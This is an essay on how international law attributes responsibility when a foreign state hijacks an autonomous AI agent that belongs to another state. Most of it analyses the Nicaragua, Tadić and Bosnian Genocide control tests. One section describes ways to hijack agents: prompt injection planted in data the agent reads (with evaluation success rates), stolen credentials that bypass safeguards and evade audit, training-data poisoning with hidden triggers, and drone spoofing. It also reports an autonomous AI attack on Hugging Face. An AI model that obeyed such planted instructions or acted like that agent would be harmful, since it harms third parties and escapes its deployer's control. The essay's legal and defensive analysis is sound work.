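# State Responsibility When a Foreign Actor Hijacks an Autonomous Agent

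## How states become responsible and how agents are hijacked

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking an obligation and what it then owes the states it wronged. Courts and diplomats developed its rules in disputes over naval mines, seized embassies and armed rebels. Lawyers now have to apply those rules when one party deploys an autonomous agent, a foreign state or a group working for it hijacks the agent, and the agent harms a country unconnected to either.

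An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions, without step-by-step human direction. For example, an operator might set the goal of keeping a server's downtime low, and the agent works out the steps. Most software agents today have a large language model at their core. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists tools, outside data, a memory and a planning routine as the components around the model. Hijacking means taking over an agent, wholly or in part, without the consent of its deployer, the state or private party that put it into operation.

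Suppose State A's transport ministry deploys an agent to manage freight and runs it on servers in State C. Contractors working for State B plant instructions in data that the agent reads for its work. The agent follows them and disables a port system in State D, which loses 100 million dollars. Nobody in A wanted this, and the government of C may never have heard of the agent. In a variant, a private company in A deploys the agent and the ministry is not involved.

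### Attribution and breach

The governing text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but much of the text counts as custom, which binds states without their signature. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Articles 4 to 11, which cover attribution, are custom. States plead these articles in litigation, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has repeatedly endorsed them.

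Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of certain people as an act of the state.

There is no general third condition, such as damage or fault. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) reject the view that a claimant must always show damage. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by not enacting it, whether or not anyone is harmed. They also reject a general requirement of fault. A state's intention matters only if the obligation itself includes a mental element, as with genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. So D need not prove that B meant to cost it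 100 million dollars, or meant to hit that port at all, unless the obligation D relies on requires intent.

States can be responsible for omissions, which matters in a hijacking because two of the states involved may have done nothing hostile. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. In 1980 the Court held Iran responsible for the inaction of its authorities over the United States embassy in Tehran. The Commission also accepted that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, and that each state answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. D may therefore have separate claims against B for the planted instructions, against A for what its ministry did or neglected, and against C if C failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable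 steps against harm from its territory.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's function, so a transport ministry's conduct counts as State A's just as the army's does. B's contractors are a proxy and probably not an organ. Under Article 8, their conduct becomes B's if they in fact acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control, though international courts have disagreed about how much control is required. The Articles deal only with the responsibility of states, and the acts of the private company in the variant do not become A's just because it has its office in A.

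The agent itself has no place in this scheme, because an act of the state, the Commission wrote in 2001, must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state and that accountability for the harm they do is therefore "not a given". Chen and colleagues argue more cautiously that systems that run with little human intervention obscure the human agency that responsibility has traditionally required. Their account fits the port case better. Officials chose to deploy the agent and contractors chose to plant the instructions, so there is plenty of human conduct to attribute, but it is difficult to connect that conduct to what happened at the port.

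These are what lawyers call secondary rules, which determine when conduct counts as the state's, what excuses a breach, and what the state owes afterwards. Primary rules are the obligations themselves. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the Commission's project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Articles contain only secondary rules. D could therefore win every argument about attribution and still lose its case, because no provision in the Articles makes it unlawful to disable a foreign port with software, and D has to find that obligation outside the Articles.

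### Technical, political and legal attribution

Engineers, ministers and lawyers mean different things by "attribution", and Chen and colleagues separate three senses. Technical attribution uses forensics to establish where an operation came from, what methods it used and what infrastructure it ran on. Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state is to blame, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution assigns conduct to a state under the Articles, and it is the only one of the three that can help to establish a wrongful act.

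When an agent is hijacked, attribution in the technical sense no longer matches attribution in the legal sense. Investigators in D who follow the traffic back from the port will reach a server in C and, with help, an agent that belongs to A's ministry. Every link in that trace is correct, but it leads to a victim of the hijacking. Even this trace requires cooperation, because different parties hold different pieces of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the service under attack can see the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but cannot identify from them the company that supplied the model or the customer account behind the agent.

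*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into technical (which state's system acted), operational (who deployed it) and command (who commanded the deployment). A finding at one level does not settle another, which is welcome. But technical attribution requires forensic evidence, such as code fingerprints and the origin of the infrastructure, that a system under the state's control carried out the operation. Code and infrastructure mainly show whose system it was. If A's system is hijacked, A has lost control of it, but the fingerprints and the deployment record would still point to A.

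In a recent example of political attribution, the Baltic states' diplomats in Moscow jointly protested on 10 July 2026 against a Russian official's statements about drones that had strayed into Baltic airspace, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). They denied having opened that airspace for attacks on Russia and blamed Russia for the incursions. Such a protest has diplomatic weight, but it cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use to press a wrongdoer to comply. Countermeasures require a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the state they target.

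### The obligations at stake

D has three main candidates for the obligation that was breached: the ban on force, the rule against intervention and respect for sovereignty.

The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. A cyber operation clearly breaks this rule if it causes destruction or deaths on the scale of a bombing. An armed attack is a graver category that can justify self-defence, and the International Court of Justice used an operation's "scale and effects" to identify one in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical about a power grid, applies that standard to critical infrastructure. It notes that some of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known restatement of the law on cyber operations, would count severe effects on such infrastructure as an armed attack even if nothing is destroyed. Most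 lawyers would probably hesitate to call it an armed attack if a port stood idle for a week with its cranes intact, but they would hesitate less if the agent had dropped containers on dock workers.

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, so D's claim depends on showing coercion. D has a good claim if B shut the port to make D abandon a trade policy. If B's contractors were testing a technique and shut the port incidentally, B did not coerce D, despite the 100 million dollars of loss. Secret operations generally fit the rule badly, because a government that does not know it is under pressure can hardly yield to it.

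That leaves sovereignty. States disagree about what it requires and even about whether it is a rule. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01* reports no agreement on the criteria or the threshold for a violation by remote cyber operation. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* calls the search for those criteria perhaps the most operationally relevant, and hence politically delicate, legal issue in the field. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) explains that the issue is delicate because a strict rule protects a state's own networks but also outlaws its spying in other states' networks. He finds three camps in this debate.

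France and the African Union, whose common position covers 55 states, hold that a state violates another's sovereignty by any unauthorised access to infrastructure on its territory, whatever the effects. Most Western states, and Japan, accept that sovereignty is a rule of international law but follow the Tallinn Manual in requiring physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule yet exists for cyberspace and relies on a broad reading of non-intervention, while the United States has avoided taking a position.

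This disagreement has a limited effect on the port case. A disabled port system is a loss of functionality, so D can establish a breach under both the French and Japanese views. Only under the British view would D have to show coercion instead. If the agent had secretly copied the port's cargo records and left everything running, the French and Japanese views would lead to different results.

Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now want legal protection for their AI systems. He may be right about the direction, but custom depends on the practice of the states most affected as well as on how many states support a rule, and two of the most capable cyber powers have not accepted the strict view. Some other states have not stated a position. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported a survey from early 2026 in which 17 NATO allies had published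 national positions on international law in cyberspace, ten more were covered only by a common European Union declaration, and five had no position.

### Four ways to take over an agent

The first way, used in the port example, is to hide instructions in data that the agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" only for this method. This method works because an agent built on a language model generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as a single input, with no firm line between the two. A sentence in an email or on a web page can therefore act as a command.

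In CAISI's tests, attacks designed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. On a separate set of five tasks, repeating each attempt 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model dates from October 2024, so these figures don't show how vulnerable current agents are. Still, an agent's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of how it will fare against a state with time to prepare new ones.

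Khanna notes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that an attacker who uses hidden instructions never enters the system, because the agent comes to the text using access it legitimately has. Khanna is concerned with the United States computer crime statute, under which liability depends on getting past a barrier to access, but the same problem could arise between states. If unauthorised access is what violates sovereignty, as France and the African Union hold, it is at least arguable that B's contractors never accessed anything of A's, since they only wrote text and waited for the agent to read it.

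Stolen credentials do not raise this puzzle. Agents prove their identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and whoever holds the key can give orders in the agent's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such an intruder can bypass the agent's behavioural safeguards and evade audit controls. The thief may hijack the agent by using the key to command it, or may use the key to impersonate the agent while the real one is idle. The port's records could look the same in both cases.

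A third route is to tamper with the agent's software or memory, or with a component from another supplier. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, and an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker gains the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate. Tampering can also begin long before deployment. Kurosaki cites research finding that 60 dollars would have been enough to corrupt part of the data used to train major AI models, and notes that a model corrupted in training can behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A ministry might therefore deploy an agent that was already compromised when it arrived.

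The fourth way to hijack an agent, if it is a machine that moves, is to interfere with its navigation signals. Jamming blocks the satellite signal a drone uses to find its position, while spoofing replaces it with a false one and so can steer the drone somewhere else. Long-range drones are simple as autonomous agents go, but they are the closest thing to a real precedent. On 29 March 2026 two Ukrainian drones came down in south-eastern Finland. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026), Ukraine apologised and said Russian electronic warfare had thrown them off course. In May Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reported a stronger allegation from a Ukrainian official, that Russia was spoofing the drones and diverting them to strike the Baltic states. The same month DW quoted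 Estonia's military on Russian spoofing and jamming at the time a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia. The incursions continued in November, when Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, counted at least four drones in Baltic airspace in one night.

If the Ukrainian official is right, the roles closely match the port example, with Ukraine as deployer, Russia as hijacker and Latvia as injured state. *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, offers a more mundane explanation. Russia's conventional air defences cannot stop so many drones, so it relies on jamming and spoofing, and some drones drift over the border by accident. Only a small share of the hundreds of drones launched go astray, which fits this explanation better than a campaign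 of redirection, though it does not rule out deliberate diversion in a particular case. A drone that has only drifted off course has not been hijacked, because nobody has taken control of it.

If B's contractors rent an agent by opening an account with an AI company and direct it to attack D's port, they are its deployer, not its hijackers. A is then not involved, and the only remaining question is whether the contractors acted for B. The same is true if they trick the model into ignoring the company's safeguards, because they have broken the terms of service but have not taken the agent from another deployer.

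An agent can also cause harm without any outsider being involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* recounts a 2026 autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack came out of an evaluation in which OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity. When the port first stops working, D will not know whether the agent was hijacked, was rented or went wrong by itself.

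## The effective control and overall control tests

Suppose investigators in State D trace the operation through the server and the agent to State B's contractors. D must then show that the contractors fall under Article 8, which covers people "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". A written order from B to shut the port would be enough. Without one, D has to argue that B controlled the contractors. Courts have disagreed about how much control is required in three judgments about rebels and militias, which lawyers now apply to all kinds of proxies, including hackers.

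### Nicaragua (1986)

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1986 in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually known as *Nicaragua*. At paragraph 108 the Court held that the American authorities had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the FDN", one of the two main contra forces. According to press reports, the CIA's first budget for the operation was $19.5 million, followed by another $19 million late in 1981. Congress later allowed up to $24 million for 1984. The contras grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The CIA also supplied aircraft and intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, and worked closely with the rebels in planning some operations. A former FDN leader, Edgar Chamorro, swore in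 an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the force's political leaders. He also said that it told the rebels to spare farms and crops in 1983 and to do the opposite in 1984.

Nicaragua argued that the contras had no autonomy, so every kidnapping or killing by a contra was an act of the United States. The International Court of Justice would have accepted this only if the contras had been in "complete dependence" on the United States, which would have made them equivalent to a state organ. The judges agreed in paragraph 109 that the United States had a potential for control because it could stop the aid, but they wanted evidence that it had used this potential across all the contras' activities. They also noted that armed bands had opposed the Sandinistas before any American help arrived, and that the contras kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October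 1984. The Court accepted that the contras had been completely dependent on American aid in the first years of the programme, but even for those years it found too little evidence of how far the United States had actually directed them.

That left the narrower claim that the United States had controlled the contras when they committed particular abuses. In paragraph 115 the Court held that American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations, even if "preponderant or decisive", was insufficient in itself to attribute the abuses to the United States. The contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua therefore had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses occurred.

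Complete dependence attributes more conduct to a state than effective control does. If a group depends completely on a state and the state runs it in practice, everything the group does in that role is the state's conduct, without proof that the state ordered each act. Effective control covers only the operation the state controlled, and the group's other acts remain private. If CIA officers had directed a contra raid on a fuel depot, the United States would have been responsible for what the contras did in that raid, but not for a kidnapping that the same men carried out on their own a week later.

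Nicaragua did meet the effective control test for a different group, the Latin American operatives whom the CIA paid to mine Nicaraguan harbours and attack oil installations. The CIA called them "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". The International Court of Justice attributed attacks by these operatives to the United States because American agents had taken part in planning, directing, supporting and executing them (paragraph 86).

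The Court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct toward the contras. Paragraph 116 distinguishes that conduct from the contras' acts, and the Court went on to hold that arming and training the contras breached the ban on the use of force and the rule of non-intervention. It applied the same distinction to a CIA manual, written for the contras in 1983, that advised them on how to "neutralize" judges and police officials. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging violations of humanitarian law by producing and distributing the manual, but not for any killings by contras who had read it.

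### Tadić (1999)

Thirteen years later the same question came up in a criminal trial. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was charged with crimes against Bosnian Muslims and Croats in north-western Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, which applied only if the war was international. Until 19 May 1992 it clearly was, because the Yugoslav army was fighting in Bosnia. On that day the army formally withdrew, leaving behind a well-supplied Bosnian Serb army. Although no state was on trial, the Appeals Chamber of the ICTY (1999), the United Nations criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, therefore had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were still acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro).

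The prosecution urged the judges to set aside the law of state responsibility and look for a test in humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The judges could have done so, and this might have avoided the conflict between the courts. But in paragraphs 98 to 105, the Chamber reasoned that humanitarian law had no test of its own and that both fields raised the same question of when a person without official status acts as a *de facto* organ of a state. It therefore had to address *Nicaragua*, and it rejected the effective control test on two grounds.

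The Chamber argued from the purpose of the rule (paragraph 116 onward), which is to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. Attribution requires some control, but the Chamber saw no reason for the threshold to be equally high in every situation. A hired individual acts alone, whereas a member of an organised armed group belongs to a chain of command and normally does what the head of the group wants, so a state that controls the group as a whole doesn't need to instruct each member. The Chamber compared this with the rule that a state is responsible for its soldiers even when they disobey orders. In the *Youmans* case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after soldiers sent by a local official to protect Americans from a mob disobeyed their orders and joined it. The Chamber thought a state should be responsible in the same way for an organised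 group under its overall control.

The other ground, which begins at paragraph 124, was that courts and states had in practice accepted less control than *Nicaragua* required. The Chamber cited three cases in which the court had not looked for specific instructions. A claims tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans from their house in 1979, kept them in a hotel for three days and took their money at the airport. In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the acts of the authorities in northern Cyprus without asking whether Turkey controlled their policies in detail. A German court treated Bosnian Serb fighters as acting for Belgrade.

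These cases support the Chamber's position less strongly than it claimed. The claims tribunal had an alternative basis for its decision, that the guards were exercising governmental authority in the absence of the official authorities. Article 9 of the Articles on State Responsibility now covers that situation separately. *Loizidou* depended on the large number of Turkish troops in northern Cyprus, and the Chamber acknowledged that the case was not about controlling armed forces abroad. The German court was deciding whether a conflict was international. *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* (Eatwell, 2019) argues that the Chamber misinterpreted and misapplied the case law. The Chamber's argument from purpose is stronger than its argument from these cases.

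According to paragraphs 131, 137 and 145, overall control has two elements. The state must finance, train or equip the group or give it operational support, and it must also help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity. It does not have to choose targets or direct individual operations. Support alone is not enough, and the Chamber pointed out that states had not generally blamed the backers of the Palestine Liberation Organization or the African National Congress for those movements' acts, although some of the backers had provided bases and military aid. If both elements are present, the state is responsible for everything the group does, including acts the state did not order or had forbidden.

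The ICTY varied the evidence it required according to the circumstances. Under paragraph 138, a claimant needs more extensive and compelling evidence if the fighting takes place outside the controlling state. Under paragraph 140, the threshold is easier to meet if that state is a neighbour trying to gain territory through the forces it controls, which was how the Chamber saw Belgrade. The Chamber found that the Yugoslav army had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992, so the war was international throughout.

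*Tadić* sets a looser test than effective control only for organised, hierarchical groups. For individuals and for groups without a military structure, paragraphs 118 and 137 require the state to have given specific instructions for the unlawful act or to have publicly approved it afterwards. The Chamber's examples include a person hired to blow up a power station and the students who seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The students were not acting for Iran when they broke in, but they became its agents once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation.

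The Chamber also recognised two less familiar situations. Under paragraph 119, a state is responsible if it gives a private person a lawful task and the person carries it out unlawfully. The example is a private detective who mistreats the foreign diplomat he is supposed to guard. Under paragraph 141, a private person can count as an official by behaving as one, like the Dutch civilian who wore a German uniform while taking part in killings in occupied Poland.

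### Article 8 and its commentary (2001)

The International Law Commission finished the Articles two years after *Tadić*. Under Article 8, a claimant needs to show only one of instructions, direction or control, but it must relate to the unlawful conduct. The Commission explained in its commentary that the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct must have been an integral part of it, which is very close to the test in *Nicaragua*. Conduct that was only incidental to the operation and escaped the state's control remains private.

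The Commission was more diplomatic about *Tadić*. It observed that the tribunal was concerned with individual guilt and the applicable rules of humanitarian law, and that the facts differed from those in *Nicaragua*. It added that the necessary degree of control must in any event be judged case by case. Supporters of the overall control test can cite that last remark, although the commentary as a whole favours effective control.

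The Commission disagreed with the Chamber about the private detective who disobeys instructions. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private person does not generally take the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the people under its control ignore a particular instruction, which matters when software departs from the plan.

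### Bosnian Genocide (2007)

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia relied on *Tadić* when it asked the International Court of Justice (2007) to hold Serbia responsible for the genocide. Both cases involved the Bosnian Serb army, but the ICJ had to decide whether a state was responsible, which the judges in *Tadić* did not.

The Court first asked whether the Bosnian Serb army was a Yugoslav organ under Article 4. Yugoslavia had paid some of the army's officers and handled General Ratko Mladić's promotion in 1994. The Court held at paragraph 388 that this did not make the officers Yugoslav organs, because they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership. It then asked whether the army was completely dependent on Yugoslavia, a finding it said should be exceptional. Yugoslav support had been very important, but the two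 leaderships had disagreed over strategy, and at paragraph 394 the Court treated this as evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

In paragraph 112 of *Tadić*, the Chamber read *Nicaragua* as containing only one test of control, although the prosecution and a dissenting trial judge argued that it contained two. The International Court of Justice confirmed in paragraphs 397 to 400 that there were two. People who depend completely on a state are treated as its organs, while people under its effective control are not. In the second case, the state is responsible because its own officials gave the instructions or exercised the control that led to the breach. The control therefore has to relate to the operation itself, because if no official directed the operation, no official conduct connects the state to the breach.

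Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts spread over time, the Court should consider Belgrade's control over the campaign as a whole. The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 401, holding that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule provides for it.

The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in paragraphs 402 to 407. It pointed out that the Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. It gave great weight to the tribunal's findings of fact, but less to its views on general international law. It also denied that logic requires the same test for whether a war is international and whether a state is responsible for a particular act, since the two may require different degrees of state involvement. Its main objection was that a state is responsible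 only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretches the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

In paragraph 404, the judges accepted that overall control "may well be" suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict is international, but took no position because the case did not require one.

The Court described its own case law as settled but left a gap in its reasoning by not discussing the decisions on Iran, Mexico and Turkey that the Chamber had relied on. Those decisions only weakly support overall control, so the Court could have answered them, and its judgment would have been more persuasive if it had.

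Bosnia lost on the facts. A Dutch study concluded that Belgrade had known of the plan to attack Srebrenica, but found no evidence that Yugoslav personnel had helped to prepare the executions. A CIA study also found no basis for implicating Belgrade's forces in the massacres. In paragraph 413 the International Court of Justice concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill without Belgrade's instructions or effective control. Under *Tadić* that conclusion would not have protected Serbia, because a state with overall control is responsible even for acts it did not order. Bosnia would still have had to show that the control which existed in 1992 had lasted until July 1995, and this is not certain given the disagreements over strategy. The Court found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, but awarded Bosnia no money for that breach.

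The three tests compare as follows.

| | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must control | The group's activities in all fields, so that it is merely the state's instrument | The particular operation in which the breach occurred | The group as a whole, through support and a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military activity |
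| Over whom | Any person or group without official status | Any person or group without official status | Organised, hierarchical armed groups only |
| For what purpose | To treat the group as a state organ and attribute everything it does in that role | To attribute what the group did in that operation | To decide whether a conflict is international; also, in *Tadić*, but not in *Bosnian Genocide*, to attribute all the group's acts |
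| Support that falls short | Large subsidies, weapons and officers' salaries, if the group keeps some real independence | Money, weapons, training, target selection and general planning, without control of the operation | Money, weapons and training, without a role in organising or planning |

### The case for each test

The best argument for effective control is that it describes more accurately what each party did. Suppose a government arms a rebel movement and helps plan an offensive, during which one rebel unit massacres a village. The government neither ordered nor wanted the massacre. Under overall control, the government has committed the massacre, whereas under effective control the rebels have committed it and the government has unlawfully armed them and intervened in another country. Most people would probably find the second account closer to the truth. Attribution also matters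 in practice because it permits countermeasures and, for the gravest attacks, can support a claim of self-defence. A looser test would therefore allow lawful action against more states.

The overall control test is most persuasive when applied to a careful government, because governments use proxies partly to avoid leaving evidence of orders. A government can recruit and pay a force, help plan its campaign, and leave the details of each operation to a trusted commander. It then has most of the benefits of an army, but under the effective control test it is responsible for almost nothing the force does, and the fewer orders its officials give, the less likely it is to be held responsible. On this view, the massacre example is too generous to the government, because a state that sends an armed group into a war knows roughly what such groups do.

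Eatwell accepts that sponsors can avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length, but rejects overall control as the remedy and proposes a rule of responsibility for complicity instead. The rule would build on existing obligations, mainly in humanitarian and human rights law, not to encourage or facilitate certain acts. Its advantage is that a sponsor would be responsible for helping, without the fiction that it had committed the act itself. The existing rule on complicity, Article 16, covers only a state that helps another state, not one that helps a militia or a hacking group.

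The Court's vice-president in 2007, Awn Al-Khasawneh, proposed a narrower role for overall control. *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*, from the Institute for Research of Genocide Canada, summarizes his dissent and explains that he preferred the test for cases in which the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. This would answer the objection about the massacre, since a government that wanted the crime has little basis for objecting to being held responsible for it. But proving the shared aim may be as difficult as proving control. Al-Khasawneh also thought the Court should have required Serbia to produce unedited records of its Supreme Defence Council. His disagreement with the majority was therefore partly about evidence, and loosening the test is only one way to deal with a state that holds the documents.

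Effective control is much better supported than overall control as a statement of the present law on state responsibility, since the International Court of Justice has adopted it twice and the Commission's commentary largely agrees. It is harder to say that it is the better rule. In *Nicaragua*, the Court still held the United States responsible for arming the contras, so a proxy's sponsor does not escape all responsibility. But the sponsor answers for a different and usually lesser wrong, and the victims of the proxy's worst acts may receive nothing from it.

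### Which test applies to cyber operations

Most states that have chosen a test for cyber operations have chosen effective control. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a survey by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway as expressly following it. Brazil said in 2021 that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations was no reason to "lower the bar" for attribution. Ireland's 2023 position sets out the *Nicaragua* test and notes that the Court confirmed it in 2007. Australia, Canada and France stay close to the wording of Article 8 and do not specify how much control they would require. The survey names no state that follows the overall control test, only the International Committee of the Red Cross.

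Germany's position, also from 2021, requires control over a "specific cyber operation or set of cyber operations", but the state need not know the technical particulars in detail or influence them. This is sensible, since a minister who orders an intrusion will rarely know which vulnerability the hackers used. By including sets of operations, Germany arguably goes a little further than the Court, which in 2007 required control over each operation and refused to consider the campaign as a whole. A state that directed a six-month hacking campaign without approving each intrusion might be responsible on Germany's view but not on the Court's.

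The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the two tests to separate questions, as the Court did. It uses effective control to attribute a proxy's cyber operations to a state, and overall control to decide whether a state's involvement with an armed group makes a conflict international.

In a March 2026 analysis of Russia's cyber proxies, the London policy institute Chatham House also presents effective control as the International Court of Justice's test for attribution. But it considers overall control generally enough to make states that are parties to an armed conflict responsible for a proxy's breaches of humanitarian law. The Court did not go that far, accepting only that overall control might be used to classify conflicts. If Chatham House is right, the same relationship between a ministry and a hacking group could make the state responsible in wartime but not in peacetime.

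The European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* does little to settle this. The court held that armed separatists in eastern Ukraine had been under Russia's control. According to Chatham House, it also held that they became Russian organs once Russia had formally integrated them into its military hierarchy. From that point Article 4 applies and a claimant no longer has to meet a control test, but few hacking groups will ever be integrated in this way.

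Some commentators want a lower threshold for cyber operations, either overall control or "soft control". According to Chatham House, they argue that the present tests date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly only states could supply. A hacking group can now buy its tools cheaply and doesn't need a state to equip it.

The argument is sound, but it also counts against overall control. That test too starts from money, equipment, training or operational support, so a group that needs none of these from a state will often fail it. It also applies only to organised, hierarchical groups. For a loose collection of volunteers on a messaging app, even *Tadić* requires specific instructions or public approval. Overall control would therefore make the most difference for established contractors with a command structure and a long relationship with one ministry. It would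 matter little for a ransomware gang such as LockBit, which Chatham House thinks is unlikely to satisfy Article 8 as it stands. A state that merely tolerates such a gang, or encourages it from a distance, does not control it under either test.

The rule is unlikely to change soon, because agreement would take years and the states that benefit from weak attribution would oppose it. Governments have also created few occasions to apply the present rule to a real case. Chatham House found that states had often publicly blamed other states for cyber operations, but that none had explicitly connected such an accusation to a violation of international law. The positions of Brazil, Germany and the others therefore describe how these governments would decide a case, and no international court has yet tested them in a cyber dispute.

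## When the hijacking is an act of the foreign state

D has to meet a control test only because State B used contractors. If officers of B's army or intelligence service planted the instructions, Article 4 makes the hijacking an act of B, and D does not have to show that anyone senior ordered it or knew about it. Article 5 does the same for some bodies outside the state that exercise public powers. A lawyer for D would therefore look into who employed the hijackers before arguing about control.

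### Officers and bodies with public powers

Article 4 covers officials of every rank, and B cannot avoid it by denying in its own law that a hacking unit belongs to the state. Chatham House's examples of such units are Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, Bureau 121 of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, and Israel's Unit 8200. It adds that such a unit must depend completely on the state and have no real autonomy in its decisions, but this seems to mix two rules. Complete dependence is the test for groups without official status. If B's law places a unit in the army, the unit is an organ of the state even if it chooses its targets freely.

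Under Article 7, B is also responsible for the acts of officers who disobey orders, as Mexico was for its soldiers in *Youmans*, if they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them. So if B tells an intelligence officer only to watch A's freight agent, and the officer uses the agent to shut D's port, the shutdown is still an act of B.

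An officer who hijacks the agent in the evening to make money is harder to classify. Purely private acts by officials are not attributable to the state, and the usual test for an official act is whether the person appeared to have authority. Caire's killers made their position obvious by taking him to a barracks, but hijackers hide who they are. D could still rely on the other half of the reasoning in *Caire*, that the state supplied the means, if the officer used the service's software or keys the service had stolen.

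Article 5 covers a person or body that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. The claimant does not have to prove that the state controlled the firm, and the firm's discretion does not matter, but the conduct must be an exercise of the governmental authority. A railway company with police powers, for example, acts as the state when it makes arrests but not when it sells tickets.

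Suppose B's law empowers a telecoms company to intercept foreign communications. If the company hijacks A's agent to carry out an interception, the hijacking is an act of B, even if nobody in the government knew and the company exceeded its powers. If it hijacks the agent to learn a competitor's freight prices, B is not responsible under Article 5. The article will not cover most hacking contractors, because a contract to do a job is not a legal grant of public power. A law allowing all citizens to hack back against foreign attackers would not be enough either, since Article 5 requires a specific grant and excludes general permissions for self-help.

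Chatham House considers Article 5 hard to satisfy for Russia's cyber proxies. But it reports an argument that the article could cover Russian agencies' attempts to influence the 2016 American election, even if some of the conduct was private, because the attempts were so systematic that the state ought to have known about them. This is a somewhat broad reading of the article. Systematic conduct makes it easier to believe that a body was acting officially, but D would still have to find the law that gave the body its powers.

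### Instructions, direction and control

Everyone else comes under Article 8. Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* that the article's three terms, instructions, direction and control, are separate standards, though many lawyers merge two or all three of them. The earlier argument about effective and overall control concerns only the third.

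His main evidence is the drafting history. In 1974 Roberto Ago proposed a rule for people "acting on behalf of" a state, meaning people a state organ had actually appointed to a task. In 1998 a later rapporteur, James Crawford, added people under a state's "direction and control", partly because an express instruction to do something unlawful is very difficult to prove. The drafting committee then replaced "and" with "or" so that claimants would not have to prove both.

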